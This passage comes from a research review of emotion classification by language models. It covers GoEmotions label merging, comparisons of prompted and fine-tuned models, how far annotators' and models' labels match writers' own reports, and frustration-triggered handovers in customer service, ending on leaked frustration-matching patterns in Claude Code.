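Most of the gain comes from no longer counting some mistakes. If the annotators chose disappointment and BERT chose sadness, that counts as two errors under the longer list (a missed disappointment and a false sadness) but as a correct answer under the shorter one. Merging also removes grief's score of zero from the average and gives the model more examples of each remaining label. Disgust improved even though no other label was merged into it. Its precision rose from 0.34 to 0.52 while its recall fell from 0.66 to 0.53, so the shorter list also changed how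 readily the model assigned a label.

The higher score comes from merging emotions, which loses distinctions that may matter to whoever uses the labels. Disapproval becomes anger, so a customer who calmly argues for a longer return period is labeled angry. Disappointment and embarrassment both become sadness. "Sadness" would be correct for the customer with the third faulty replacement whether she was let down by the product or felt foolish for ordering it again, and the shop could not tell which from the label. A company that sees a macro F1 of 0.64 advertised for an emotion classifier should ask how many emotions it covers.

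### How small language models group emotions

Iyer and colleagues asked whether language models make the fine distinctions in GoEmotions or mostly broader ones. They tested seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 36,308 comments with one label each. None of the models had been trained for the task.

When the prompt included the list of 28 labels, the six larger models had a macro F1 of 0.208 to 0.289, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, had 0.055. When asked to choose between the four sentiment labels instead, the larger six scored 0.351 to 0.433. The researchers also converted each model's answers from the list of 28 to sentiment labels. For five of the six larger models, the converted answers scored as well as the direct ones or better. Much of the improvement therefore comes from more lenient scoring, as it did when Demszky and colleagues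 merged their labels, and is weak evidence that the models identify sentiment more accurately than specific emotions.

The researchers then grouped the models' activations without using the emotion labels. They used k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups by how close together they are, and tried every number of groups from 2 to 35. In all seven models, two groups gave the clearest separation, and these largely divided positive from negative comments. Treating one group as positive and the other as negative classified 78–84% of comments correctly, averaged over the two sentiments. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not fit neatly into either group.

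Within this broad division, emotions from the same Ekman-style family fell into the same cluster about twice as often as emotions from different families. Out of 378 possible pairs, fear and nervousness were among the three closest in every model, and embarrassment and remorse were among the seven closest. The second pairing makes sense because a message like "I feel stupid for ordering again" could express either embarrassment at looking foolish or remorse about the order.

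Iyer and colleagues call this pattern "overcompression", but the models' activations still contain finer distinctions. Linear probes trained on those activations predicted the 28 labels with a macro F1 of 0.360 to 0.404, well above the score for the models' own answers. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on GoEmotions labels while the models had only a prompt. Still, the probes could not have scored this well if the activations encoded only whether a message was positive or negative.

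The clustering results have other limits. The grouping by family was much less consistent under a different clustering method. The researchers also left out comments with several labels, where neighbouring emotions often overlap. Human annotators' ratings cluster by sentiment too, so a broad positive–negative split is not unique to language models.

These scores show what a developer can expect from a small model without any training for the task. They are not a fair test of whether models of this size are worse than BERT at recognising emotion. BERT was trained on tens of thousands of GoEmotions comments, from which it learned how these particular annotators used each label, while the small models were given only the labels' names.

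### What each of the three labels is confused with

In their appendix, Demszky and colleagues name only three pairs of emotions that BERT confused (grief with sadness, pride with admiration, and nervousness with fear), and none includes disappointment, disapproval or embarrassment. Later studies provide some of the missing information.

For each label, Inoshita and colleagues compared how often each of their four models assigned it with how often the annotators did. They also measured whether the model and the annotators assigned it to the same comments. They deliberately oversampled comments on which the annotators disagreed completely (25% of the sample, against about 6% of the full dataset), so the models probably agreed with the annotators less than they would on ordinary GoEmotions comments.

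**Disappointment.** Three of the models assigned disappointment 1 to 3 percentage points more often than the annotators did, and Llama 3.1 8B assigned it 10 points more often. On individual comments, all four models correlated weakly with the annotators (0.20 to 0.27), below the 0.3 threshold under which Inoshita and colleagues recommend human checks. The models probably confuse disappointment most often with sadness, annoyance and disapproval, because a reader who doesn't know what the writer had hoped for sees only the displeasure.

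**Disapproval** was the label that three of the four models overused most. GPT-5.4-mini assigned it 18 percentage points more often than the annotators, Claude Haiku 4.5 16 points more often, and Llama 3.1 8B 27 points more often. All three also used "neutral" less often than the annotators did, which suggests that they gave the disapproval label to some comments that people considered neutral. Qwen3-8B overused disapproval by only 2 points but "neutral" by 16.

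Part of the excess may come from the instructions, because the prompt told the models to select all the emotions that applied, whereas the annotators had to be reasonably confident of each one. But that would inflate every label, and disapproval rose the most in these three models. The definition of disapproval requires only an unfavourable opinion, so a model that applies it literally will find a lot of disapproval on Reddit.

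**Embarrassment.** All four models assigned embarrassment about as often as the annotators did, within 1 percentage point, but often to different comments (correlations of 0.18 to 0.25). A company that checked only the totals could think its software measured embarrassment accurately even though it was flagging the wrong customers.

In Bommana and colleagues' scenes without emotion words, GPT-5.5 identified 95% of the embarrassed characters, but it also labelled some angry, sad, disgusted and frightened characters as embarrassed. Its precision was 71%, which means it labelled about 281 characters as embarrassed and was right about 200 of them. About a fifth of the upset characters in these scenes were embarrassed. If the same error rates applied to the 1,000 invented customer messages, only 50 of which came from embarrassed customers, precision would fall to about 33%.

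Embarrassment may be unusually easy to find in these scenes because GPT-5.2 wrote them under instructions to include a specific trigger for each emotion, such as a person spilling a drink on a colleague. The writer of a short comment, by contrast, may leave out whatever was embarrassing.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models in 2026

Three studies from 2026 compared prompted models with fine-tuned ones on the same texts. *EmoS* includes a test on 800 Reddit comments from GoEmotions with high-confidence labels. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, used ten datasets in five languages, with the labels reduced to joy, sadness, anger and fear. Motger, Catot and Oriol, in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, studied 1,090 sentences from app reviews, which are closer to customer feedback than most Reddit comments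 are. The table shows macro F1 on four of these tests.

| Test | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, 800 high-confidence comments | 0.53 (Gemini 3) | 0.63 (Qwen 3) |
| GoEmotions, four emotions | 0.56 (GPT-6 Luna) | 0.78 (small multilingual model) |
| German Reddit posts, four emotions | 0.85 (GPT-6 Luna) | 0.71 (small multilingual model) |
| App reviews, eight emotions and neutral | 0.64 (best of several) | 0.45 (small English model) |

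Only scores in the same row can be compared reasonably fairly, because both models were tested on the same texts and labels. Gemini 3's 0.53 can't be fairly compared with BERT's 0.46 from 2020, for example, because BERT's test also included comments with less certain labels. The average also doesn't show how much scores differ between emotions. Fine-tuning raised Qwen 3's F1 for disgust from 0.30 to 0.76 but lowered it for joy from 0.65 to 0.57. The fine-tuned Qwen 3 found more of the rarer emotions than Gemini 3 did, but it also raised more false alarms.

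GPT-6 Luna trailed a much smaller fine-tuned model by 22 points on GoEmotions but led it by 14 on German posts. The amount of training data explains part of this reversal, since the small model learned from 24,802 comments for GoEmotions and only 1,388 German posts. The labelling rules probably matter too. Piccolo and colleagues used the Ekman-style groups for GoEmotions, so a calm objection counted as "anger" and embarrassment counted as "sadness". A fine-tuned model can learn these conventions from examples, while GPT-6 Luna had only a short description of each emotion.

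Another of their results supports this explanation. Models fine-tuned on the other datasets had learned to classify emotions under different rules, and they scored only 0.52 to 0.61 on GoEmotions, close to GPT-6 Luna's score.

Across all ten datasets, GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.706 and the best fine-tuned model 0.717, too small a difference to establish which is better. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a new dataset either approach could score about 20 points higher than the other. The choice therefore depends on what labelled data a company has. Fine-tuning is a good choice for a company with many thousands of messages labelled under its own rules. A company with no labelled data must realistically choose between prompting and a classifier trained on someone else's data, and GPT-6 Luna scored 9 to 15 points higher than such classifiers on average.

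With fewer than 900 labelled sentences to learn from in each round of testing, the small models did much worse on the app reviews than the best prompted model. Motger and colleagues also gave the prompted models the guidelines that the human annotators had used, an advantage GPT-6 Luna lacked. When the researchers added artificial reviews for the rarer emotions and gave rare labels more weight in training, the score of the best single fine-tuned model rose from 0.39 to 0.59, with the largest gains on emotions it had previously missed altogether. That model was also up to a thousand times faster than the prompted models, which matters to a company with millions of reviews.

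Fine-tuned classifiers can fail badly on unfamiliar writing. A classifier trained on GoEmotions scored 79.6 out of 100 on ten emotions from that dataset but 29.0 on Bommana and colleagues' scenes. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of working out which character feels what. But they scored the classifier only on the five positive or five negative emotions that could apply to the character in question, which removed much of that difficulty. The scenes' lack of emotion words is at least as plausible a cause.

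GPT-5.5 scored 67.3 on the same scenes, against 93.0 for people. The human score is somewhat inflated because it compares two annotators' own labels with final labels that the same two people agreed on. The gap is still wide, but GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models, and Piccolo and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning turned off, so these results may understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

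### Other languages

Most of these results concern English. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes 28 of the new datasets used in the SemEval-2025 competition. Fluent speakers labelled the texts, most of which are in languages that previously had little such data. The competition covered anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise, so it provides no scores for disappointment, disapproval or embarrassment.

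| Language | Best macro F1 | Training texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.93 | 2,556 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 2,679 |
| English | 0.82 | 2,768 |
| German | 0.74 | 2,603 |
| Yoruba | 0.46 | 2,992 |
| Swahili | 0.39 | 3,307 |
| Emakhuwa (spoken in Mozambique) | 0.33 | 1,551 |

A likely reason for these differences is that the language models' general training included far less Swahili, Yoruba and Emakhuwa. The number of labelled examples does not explain them, since Swahili had more than English. The best entries used large models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the gap may have narrowed.

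The type of text also differs between languages, so ranking the languages by score is risky. Muhammad and colleagues asked people to invent emotional sentences for the Hindi dataset, which are probably easier to classify than ordinary posts. The Yoruba and Emakhuwa datasets include news, which tends to express emotion less openly. A score of 0.93 in Hindi therefore does not mean that software would classify a Hindi customer's complaint more accurately than an English one.

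Another part of the competition tested systems that had labelled examples only from languages other than the target language. The best scores for English and Swahili fell only slightly, to 0.80 and 0.38, but the best score for Emakhuwa fell from 0.33 to 0.21. A company that trains a classifier on English messages and uses it for all its customers could therefore get usable results in some languages and very poor ones in others. It would need labelled messages in each language to find out which.

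## When the label and the writer disagree

The GoEmotions scores in the previous section compare the software's labels with labels chosen by strangers. Researchers have to ask the writers what they felt to find out how often either set of labels is right.

### Asking the people who wrote the posts

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users in the United States for screenshots of posts they had written in the past year. The users ticked every GoEmotions label they believed each post expressed, which produced 729 posts labeled by their own writers.

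Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 1.5) also labelled every post. The researchers took a majority vote within each set of labellers and compared it with the writer's labels. They then repeated the comparison with the 28 labels merged into seven groups.

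| Labellers | Precision | Recall | Macro F1, 28 labels | Macro F1, 7 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who shared the writer's traits | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Annotators who did not | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Agreement between the writers and the other labellers ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. For at least half of the posts, the labels chosen by a majority of the dissimilar annotators included none of the writer's own. Confusion between near-synonyms such as joy and excitement explains only part of this disagreement, because the scores stayed low after such labels were merged.

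The models did better because they had higher recall, finding half of the emotions that writers reported while the annotators found less than a third. The models' labels were no more precise. Voting may have exaggerated the difference in recall, because the models tended to agree with each other and so their labels were usually kept, while an emotion that only one annotator noticed was dropped. Individual annotators who shared the writer's traits had an average recall of 0.39, although the researchers calculated this figure differently.

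Writers also reported more emotions than strangers usually do. Of the posts writers did not mark as neutral, 62% had at least two labels and 22% had four or more, while most GoEmotions comments have only one. The two datasets used different posts and instructions, but software that returns a single emotion would still miss part of what many of these writers reported.

For disappointment, disapproval and embarrassment, Li and colleagues give exact figures only for how often annotators agreed. The annotators were unanimous about whether a post expressed disappointment in 62% of cases, disapproval in 66% and embarrassment in 86%. These figures include posts where everyone agreed that the emotion was absent, which probably account for most of the 86%. Disapproval and annoyance produced the most tied votes (8% of posts each). The writers themselves often ticked disappointment and annoyance together,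 so a program that returns only one of them may be correct but incomplete.

The study has important limits. The writers labelled what they thought they had expressed, which may differ from what they felt. More than half of the posts (56%) included images, which the annotators and models also saw. The writers' labels may also contain mistakes. The researchers judged that 9% had no reasonable basis in the post, but kept them because no outsider can check what a writer felt. The models are from 2024.

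### Later comparisons with writers

Bagdon and colleagues ran the closest replication, collecting 7,200 posts from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. Every post combined text with an image, and the writers chose from six emotions. Three readers then labelled each of 1,440 posts. Individual readers matched the writers with a macro F1 of 0.47 and each other with 0.57. The gap was largest for joy, where readers scored 0.82 against each other and 0.58 against the writers.

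A fine-tuned model scored 0.51, which was significantly better than individual readers but not significantly better than a majority vote of three. It scored 0.50 with the text alone, and replacing the images with random ones made almost no difference. The images in Li and colleagues' posts may therefore have mattered less than their number suggests, at least for the software's predictions.

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, studied written customer service chats, which are closer to the message about the third faulty replacement. They recruited 179 people to discuss invented problems in Dutch with a person posing as an automated agent. Afterwards, the participants labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three annotators labelled the same messages. Agreement between participants and annotators was only 0.21 on Krippendorff's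 alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

Some of the annoyance that participants reported looked neutral to the annotators. Labat and colleagues found a 12% overlap between the messages that participants marked as annoyed and those that annotators marked as neutral. The overlap with those that annotators also marked as annoyed was only slightly larger, at 15%. Real customers have more at stake than people acting out a scenario, so their annoyance may be easier to see, or they may hide it more carefully.

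Newer models' labels still often differ from the writers' own. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations between people and chatbots, in which the people could tag changes in their own mood from a list of 20 words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted the tags from the conversations. Ten had an F1 of 0.13 to 0.14, and the other had 0.11.

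Those scores are low partly because the list contains near-synonyms, such as "scared" and "afraid", and tagging was optional. But even when Lubrano and colleagues gave partial credit for similar emotions, the best model reached only 0.28. All eleven models did worse for participants with a mental health diagnosis, averaging 0.20 with partial credit, compared with 0.31 for the other participants. The study had only 11 participants, five of them with a diagnosis, so a few people's habits could account for the difference. If the difference is real, it would be a serious problem for a chatbot offering emotional support.

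People's feelings may be easier to infer when the subject matters to them. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of speech and tested them on speakers' ratings of themselves. On one set of monologues, models that read only the transcripts predicted observers' ratings of how positive the speaker felt with an agreement score of 0.62–0.64 (1 would be perfect). For the speakers' own ratings, the score fell to 0.31–0.32. Part of the drop may be because observers rated short segments while speakers rated whole monologues. A general-purpose language model reached 0.80 on the monologues with the most personal significance, but the same model had judged which monologues were significant. These results come from speech, so they may not apply to short typed messages.

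### How many GoEmotions labels are wrong

Some labels look wrong even to other strangers. In 2022, Surge AI asked its workers whether the labels on 1,000 random GoEmotions comments were reasonably accurate, and found strong errors in 308. For example, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" was labeled "love", and "hell yeah my brother" was labeled "annoyance".

Surge AI sells data labelling and used the results to promote its service, so it had a reason to find errors. With 1,000 comments, random sampling error is only about 3 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is what counts as a strong error, and Surge AI does not say how many people judged each comment or how often they agreed. Its published examples are mostly convincing, but it would naturally have chosen its best ones.

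*Bad Labels* (2021), a blog post by a developer who does not sell a labelling service, offers some independent support. It describes training a simple model on GoEmotions and looking at the comments where the model disagreed most strongly with the labels. Obvious mistakes were easy to find, including "You're amazing thank you so much!!" without a gratitude label. This method selects the worst cases, so it cannot produce an error rate.

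In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) showed American readers 438 GoEmotions comments that GPT-4 and the original annotators had labeled differently. The readers did not know the source of each label and generally preferred GPT-4's. This suggests that some model labels counted as errors on GoEmotions are better readings than the official ones.

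The evidence is mixed. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) tested several models on labelled tweets and found that people did not prefer the models' ordinary predictions to the original labels. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o could distinguish reasonable labels from unreasonable ones, so they may be more useful for finding labels that a person should check than for replacing the annotators.

### Distinct labels can still be wrong

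The best evidence for GoEmotions is the test, mentioned earlier, in which Demszky and colleagues found 27 distinct dimensions in the annotators' judgements. They left out one annotator at a time and checked whether that person's ratings followed the patterns found in everyone else's. All 27 dimensions passed, with p-values below 0.0000015. In an earlier study of emotion in speech, only 12 of 30 categories could be separated this way.

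This is strong evidence of separability, meaning that annotators use the labels in consistently different ways. The test could not measure validity, which is whether a label matches what the writer expressed or felt, because it compared annotators only with each other.

Suppose 100 customers end their messages with "thanks a lot", and 60 of them mean it sarcastically. Three annotators miss the sarcasm and label all 100 messages with gratitude. Sixty of the labels are wrong, even though the annotators agree completely, each annotator's labels can be predicted from the other two's, and gratitude remains distinct from every other emotion. A classifier that repeated the mistake would get a perfect score on these messages.

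So GoEmotions can have both 27 separable labels and a high error rate. Niu and colleagues point out that agreement can rise simply because the annotators are less diverse, so higher agreement would not show that the labels are accurate either.

A label's meaning also depends on the dataset a classifier learned it from. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one model with a separate output for each of three datasets, then gave it 2,765 English social media texts. The output trained on the English part of BRIGHTER labelled 71% of the texts as fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions labelled 8%. Both ranked the texts by fearfulness in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90). Much of the difference in labelling came from how common the fear label was in each training set, so adjusting the scores for that frequency could largely correct the difference.

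No such adjustment would work for surprise, because the classifiers ranked the texts in opposite orders. When Öhman and Koufakou compared two collections of tweets, a classifier trained on one dataset found more surprise in the first collection, and a classifier trained on another dataset found more in the second. A company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its customers depending on which off-the-shelf classifier it chose.

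### Why readers misjudge writers

Sarcasm reverses the meaning of the words that annotators and software rely on most. Surge AI found "I love when they send in the wrong meat" labelled "love". Only the writer knows for certain whether a remark was sarcastic, so some datasets record the writer's intention. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes one for which people marked their own sarcastic tweets and rewrote them literally. Another uses Reddit comments whose writers had added "/s", a common sign for sarcasm. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which turned these comments into a test for language models, kept mainly longer ones because many shorter ones made sense only with an accompanying image or article.

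Training does not fully solve the problem for people. In *Sarc7* (2025), four trained annotators sorted 690 sarcastic lines into seven types and found brooding, deadpan and polite sarcasm the hardest to label consistently. "Thanks anyway" could be read as polite sarcasm. GPT-4o, now an old model, reached a macro F1 of 67% in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), using transcripts that did not capture the speaker's tone of voice.

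Politeness can cause similar mistakes even without irony. Of the messages in Labat and colleagues' chats that the participant or an annotator marked as grateful, 56% were marked only by an annotator. The annotators probably relied on the word "thank", which people use to end a conversation whether or not they feel grateful. Annotators also often saw gratitude when participants reported relief.

**Missing context** has the clearest evidence. Bagdon and colleagues asked both writers and readers to describe the event behind each post. Readers identified the writer's emotion with a macro F1 of 0.61 where the two descriptions were most similar and 0.34 where they differed most. Software's score also rose, from 0.51 to 0.60, when the researchers trained and tested it on the writers' descriptions instead of the posts.

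The customer's message has the same problem. "Third replacement, same fault" leaves out what the shop promised, how much the product cost and whether she had recommended it to a friend. A support agent with her order history would know some of this, but an annotator would have only the message. Even with context, more than one emotion can be plausible. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) argues that some apparent errors by language models are plausible alternative readings, because many datasets allow only one emotion per turn of a conversation.

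**Culture** is harder to assess. Surge AI blames many of the errors in GoEmotions on annotators in India who were unfamiliar with American slang, politics and jokes. Demszky and colleagues defend their choice of annotators by citing research on speech in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. They can both be right, because two people may share a concept of affection even if only one knows that "bae" is a term of affection. In Li and colleagues' study, sharing the writer's age group, gender and race improved macro F1 by only 0.04. But all the writers lived in the United States, so the study provides little evidence about misunderstandings between countries.

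Hidden feelings are the hardest to infer because the text may contain no evidence of them. In about 10% of the posts Bagdon and colleagues studied, the main emotion the writer felt differed from the main one expressed. Readers' macro F1 was 0.25 lower on these posts than on the full set. Writers often left out negative emotions they had felt but rarely expressed any they had not felt.

Embarrassment was not among the six emotions in that study, but people have more reason to hide it than most emotions, since admitting it can be embarrassing. Li and colleagues asked writers what their posts expressed, so even these self-report labels would miss hidden embarrassment. If the customer had deleted "I feel stupid for ordering again" before sending her message, she could have felt just as embarrassed, but no annotator, model or self-report label of this kind would have recorded it. A better model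 could guess that people in her position are often embarrassed, but that would be a guess about people in general.

### Stereotypes about groups

When a message contains few clues to the writer's feelings, a model may rely on assumptions about the writer's group. Researchers usually test for this by assigning the model a persona, such as a woman or a person from a particular country, and asking it which emotion fits a situation.

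In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama model given an Asian persona tended to label anger, fear and sadness as shame. With a Black persona, it often labelled sadness as anger. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) combined nationality with gender and found that answers shifted most towards anger and disgust for men and towards sadness and fear for women. A customer service system that behaved this way could treat one disappointed customer as hostile and another as sad when both had sent the same message.

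Models can be wrong about a group without following the familiar stereotype. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025), models linked women with positive emotions and men with negative ones such as anger in only four of eight experimental settings. They also predicted less anger for African-Islamic cultures, although surveys have found the highest levels of anger there.

Asking a model to answer as a member of a group is also different from asking it to interpret a message that a member of the group wrote. Li and colleagues came closer to the second by telling models the real writer's age group, gender and race. This changed precision and F1 by a statistically significant but very small amount, and the median scores stayed the same. Including such details therefore improves accuracy little and risks introducing stereotypes. Leaving them out does not remove every group difference, because dialect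 can also affect a model's judgement, as it does in the toxicity filters discussed in the section on moderation.

### When a stranger's reading is enough

In many of these uses, the realistic alternative to a model is a human reader, and human readers are not very accurate either. Li and colleagues' models matched the writers' own reports better than the annotators did, even when the annotators were of similar age and the same gender and race. If a shop's agents skim hundreds of messages a day, a good model may judge many customers' feelings at least as well as they do. But the studies compared models with strangers, and a friend of the writer or an agent who has dealt with the customer before might do much better.

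Some uses also don't depend on what the writer felt. A person drafting a complaint may want to know whether it sounds angry, and a moderator may need to know whether other people will find a comment hostile. Li and colleagues themselves accept outsiders' labels for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where the reactions of different readers matter. Perceived emotion is the right thing to measure for these purposes, provided the annotators resemble the people who will read the message.

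The emotion a customer expresses may be a better guide for replying than the one she feels. If she has hidden her embarrassment, she may not want the shop to mention it, and a polite answer to a polite complaint is usually safe. Problems arise when a company treats the label as a fact about what the customer felt, for example by recording that she was grateful and counting her complaint as resolved. A company that needs to know how customers felt could ask a sample of them soon after they write and check the software's labels against their answers.

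## Customer service and the monitoring of frustration

In customer service, an emotion label can affect how long a customer waits, whether a person takes over from a chatbot, and what the next support agent reads about them. A wrong label may therefore lead the company to treat the customer badly.

### From a message to a decision

Suppose the customer with the third faulty replacement sends her message to the shop's chatbot. A typical system first scores the message, say from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). It then updates a running score for the conversation, so that one odd message doesn't decide everything. A simple version averages the new score with the previous running score:

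Rₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × Rₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of message t, and R starts at 0. The shop has set a trigger so that a person takes over if R falls below −0.5.

The software gives her message +0.2 because of "thanks anyway", so the running score is 0.1. The chatbot sends a troubleshooting guide. She replies, "I've tried that, but thank you", which scores 0.1 and leaves the running score unchanged. Another customer with the same fault writes, "Third one broken. This sucks." That scores −0.8, for a running score of −0.4. After receiving the same guide, he writes, "wtf, I already tried that", which scores −0.9. His running score drops to −0.65, and he is transferred to a human agent.

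Averaging also causes delay. Under this rule, no first message can trigger a transfer, however furious it is.

A trigger could instead move the customer up the queue, make the chatbot's replies softer or offer a refund. After the conversation, the company can store the scores. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, describes the records that GPT-5.4 produced for 70,450 support conversations on a fundraising platform. The records included the customer's tone, an estimate of their satisfaction, any problem they had reported, the support agent's tone and a score from 0 to 10 for how well the agent had handled the request. A company can therefore use the same conversation for both the customer's record and the agent's performance figures.

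### Whether the responses help

The best evidence on transfers from chatbots to people comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an August 2024 experiment in which a chatbot handled some standard requests under human supervision. One algorithm checked the customer's wording for signs of frustration, and another checked for requests beyond the chatbot's abilities. Either could transfer the chat to the supervisor, who could also step in unprompted. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in a randomly assigned control group had handled without the chatbot.

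| Reason for the transfer | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within a week | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected frustration | 954 | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Algorithm detected a request beyond the chatbot | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Supervisor stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No transfer | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

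Wang and colleagues read their logarithmic coefficients for duration directly as percentages, which gives 40.8% for the first row. The table converts them exactly.

The first row does not prove that transferring frustrated customers made things worse. The researchers matched chats on features such as the type of problem and the tone of the first message, but not on whether the customer later became angry. Angry customers would probably have given lower ratings even without a transfer, and the study had no comparison group of angry customers who stayed with the chatbot. The result shows that a transfer at that stage usually failed to make up for the customer's bad experience.

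One reason may be that the frustration algorithm tended to act too late, towards the end of a chat, when the customer had already had several failed exchanges. The workers who took over also seemed to make less effort. They sent an average of 8.9 messages and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 10.0 messages and 58% when the handover happened because the chatbot couldn't handle a request. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on conversations that looked too hard to rescue.

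Detecting the failed request worked better than waiting for the customer to get angry. In the invented customer's case, the shop could transfer to a human agent anyone who reports a fault in a third replacement. The shop would need her order history to apply this rule, but it wouldn't have to guess how she feels.

The evidence for softer replies is modest. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) compared a chatbot that responded to users' emotions with one that did not. People rated the emotion-sensitive chatbot as more competent, but each chatbot solved the problem for about two-thirds of its users, and moods improved by similar amounts.

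In the customer service chats that Labat and colleagues collected, customers often responded to explanations and practical help with neutral or grateful messages, and to apologies and expressions of empathy with annoyed or angry ones. This doesn't show that apologies cause anger, since the pattern may be partly due to operators apologising most when something has already gone wrong. But it gives a shop little reason to expect that sympathy will make up for repeatedly sending a customer faulty products.

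### What each mistake costs

Potteiger tested the tone labels against the 3,911 conversations that customers had rated from 1 to 5. Only 355 had low ratings (3 or less). The "negative" label identified these conversations with a precision of 0.29 and a recall of 0.30. These figures imply that it flagged about 370 conversations, of which about 105 had low ratings, and missed about 250 others with low ratings.

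When asked to estimate satisfaction instead of tone, GPT-5.4 raised far fewer false alarms. Its precision rose to 0.51, but its recall barely changed, at 0.31. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the labels, and so has an interest in showing that richer labels beat ordinary sentiment analysis. However, both methods missed most of the unhappy customers.

Many of the false alarms may have been correct readings of tone, but tone is not a measure of satisfaction. A customer can be furious at the start of a chat and give it five stars after a refund.

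One of the missed customers had made a donation that went through twice. GPT-5.4 labelled the customer's tone neutral and estimated their satisfaction at 4 out of 5, but the customer rated the experience 1 and called it "a definite run around". A model could miss the customer with the third faulty replacement in the same way, and the shop could lose her business without learning why three products had the same fault.

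The blunt customer at least reaches a person, but his record may now describe him as hostile, even though "This sucks" was about the product. An agent who reads that description before his next chat may be more guarded or less willing to make an exception.

Labeling a customer as angry could lead an agent to expect hostility and start the conflict the label was meant to warn about. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) tracked anger in written disputes between buyers and sellers. Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether or not the dispute ended in agreement. Sellers soon responded with anger in disputes that ended in deadlock, while in those that ended in agreement, sellers stayed calmer and the buyers' anger faded. This is a correlation, and some buyers may have been harder to deal with, but it is a good reason not to make agents expect a fight.

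### The incentive to perform anger

If a company serves angry customers first, calm customers have a reason to act angry, even if the only benefit is talking to a person. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87% said that companies using generative AI for customer service must offer access to a human agent.

*When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study customers who can misrepresent how they feel. In the model, a company uses software to detect negative emotions and gives limited resources to the customers who express them. One conclusion is that better software can leave society worse off. In Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?*, Yu describes the result as a "rat race" of emotional escalation.

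A simplified example shows why. Suppose priority service is worth £20 to a calm customer, and acting furious costs her £10 in effort and discomfort. With accurate software, acting furious raises her chance of priority from 10% to 90%. That increase is worth 0.8 × £20 = £16, which is more than the £10 cost, so she benefits from acting furious. With unreliable software, it raises her chance only from 30% to 60%, which is worth £6, so she is better off staying calm.

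"Accurate" here means accurate about the emotion a customer expresses. Software that could recognise what customers feel would remove the incentive to feign anger, but feigned and real anger can produce the same words.

The evidence that customers do this is indirect. In a survey by Parloa, which sells AI customer service software, 53.6% of respondents admitted to working around a chatbot or phone menu to reach a person. CXM's *Parloa Study* reports that 17% swore at the bot, although asking politely was the most common tactic. Some of the people who swore were probably just angry, and many of the tactics, such as shouting "human", were meant for phone calls.

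Experiments suggest that performing anger is risky. ScienceBlog's *Consumer anger pays off* describes research by Eduardo Andrade and Teck-Hua Ho in which displays of emotion could improve a person's outcome in bargaining games, but exaggerated ones could backfire. In *Chatbots in Disguise*, participants complained to a food delivery platform and behaved strategically only when nobody had told them whether the agent was a person or a chatbot. None of these studies observed customers faking anger in typed messages to a real company that scores emotions. Customers have an incentive to fake anger wherever it gets better service, but how many do so is unknown.

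### The Claude Code frustration patterns

The best-documented case of a company monitoring users' frustration came to light by accident, after Anthropic published a version of its coding assistant, Claude Code, on 30 March 2026 with a file that exposed the program's readable source code. *Inside Claude Code* recounts how Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the file and shared the code. By 31 March, developers were examining about 512,000 lines of it.

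The leaked source code for Claude Code included a list of patterns that the program checked against each message a user typed. The list, which readers reproduced under Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026), includes "wtf", "horrible", "awful", "so frustrating", "this sucks" and stronger insults. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the program appeared to log matching messages as negative. Rahat Chowdhury, a developer, identified the value it sent to Anthropic's analytics as "is_negative: true".

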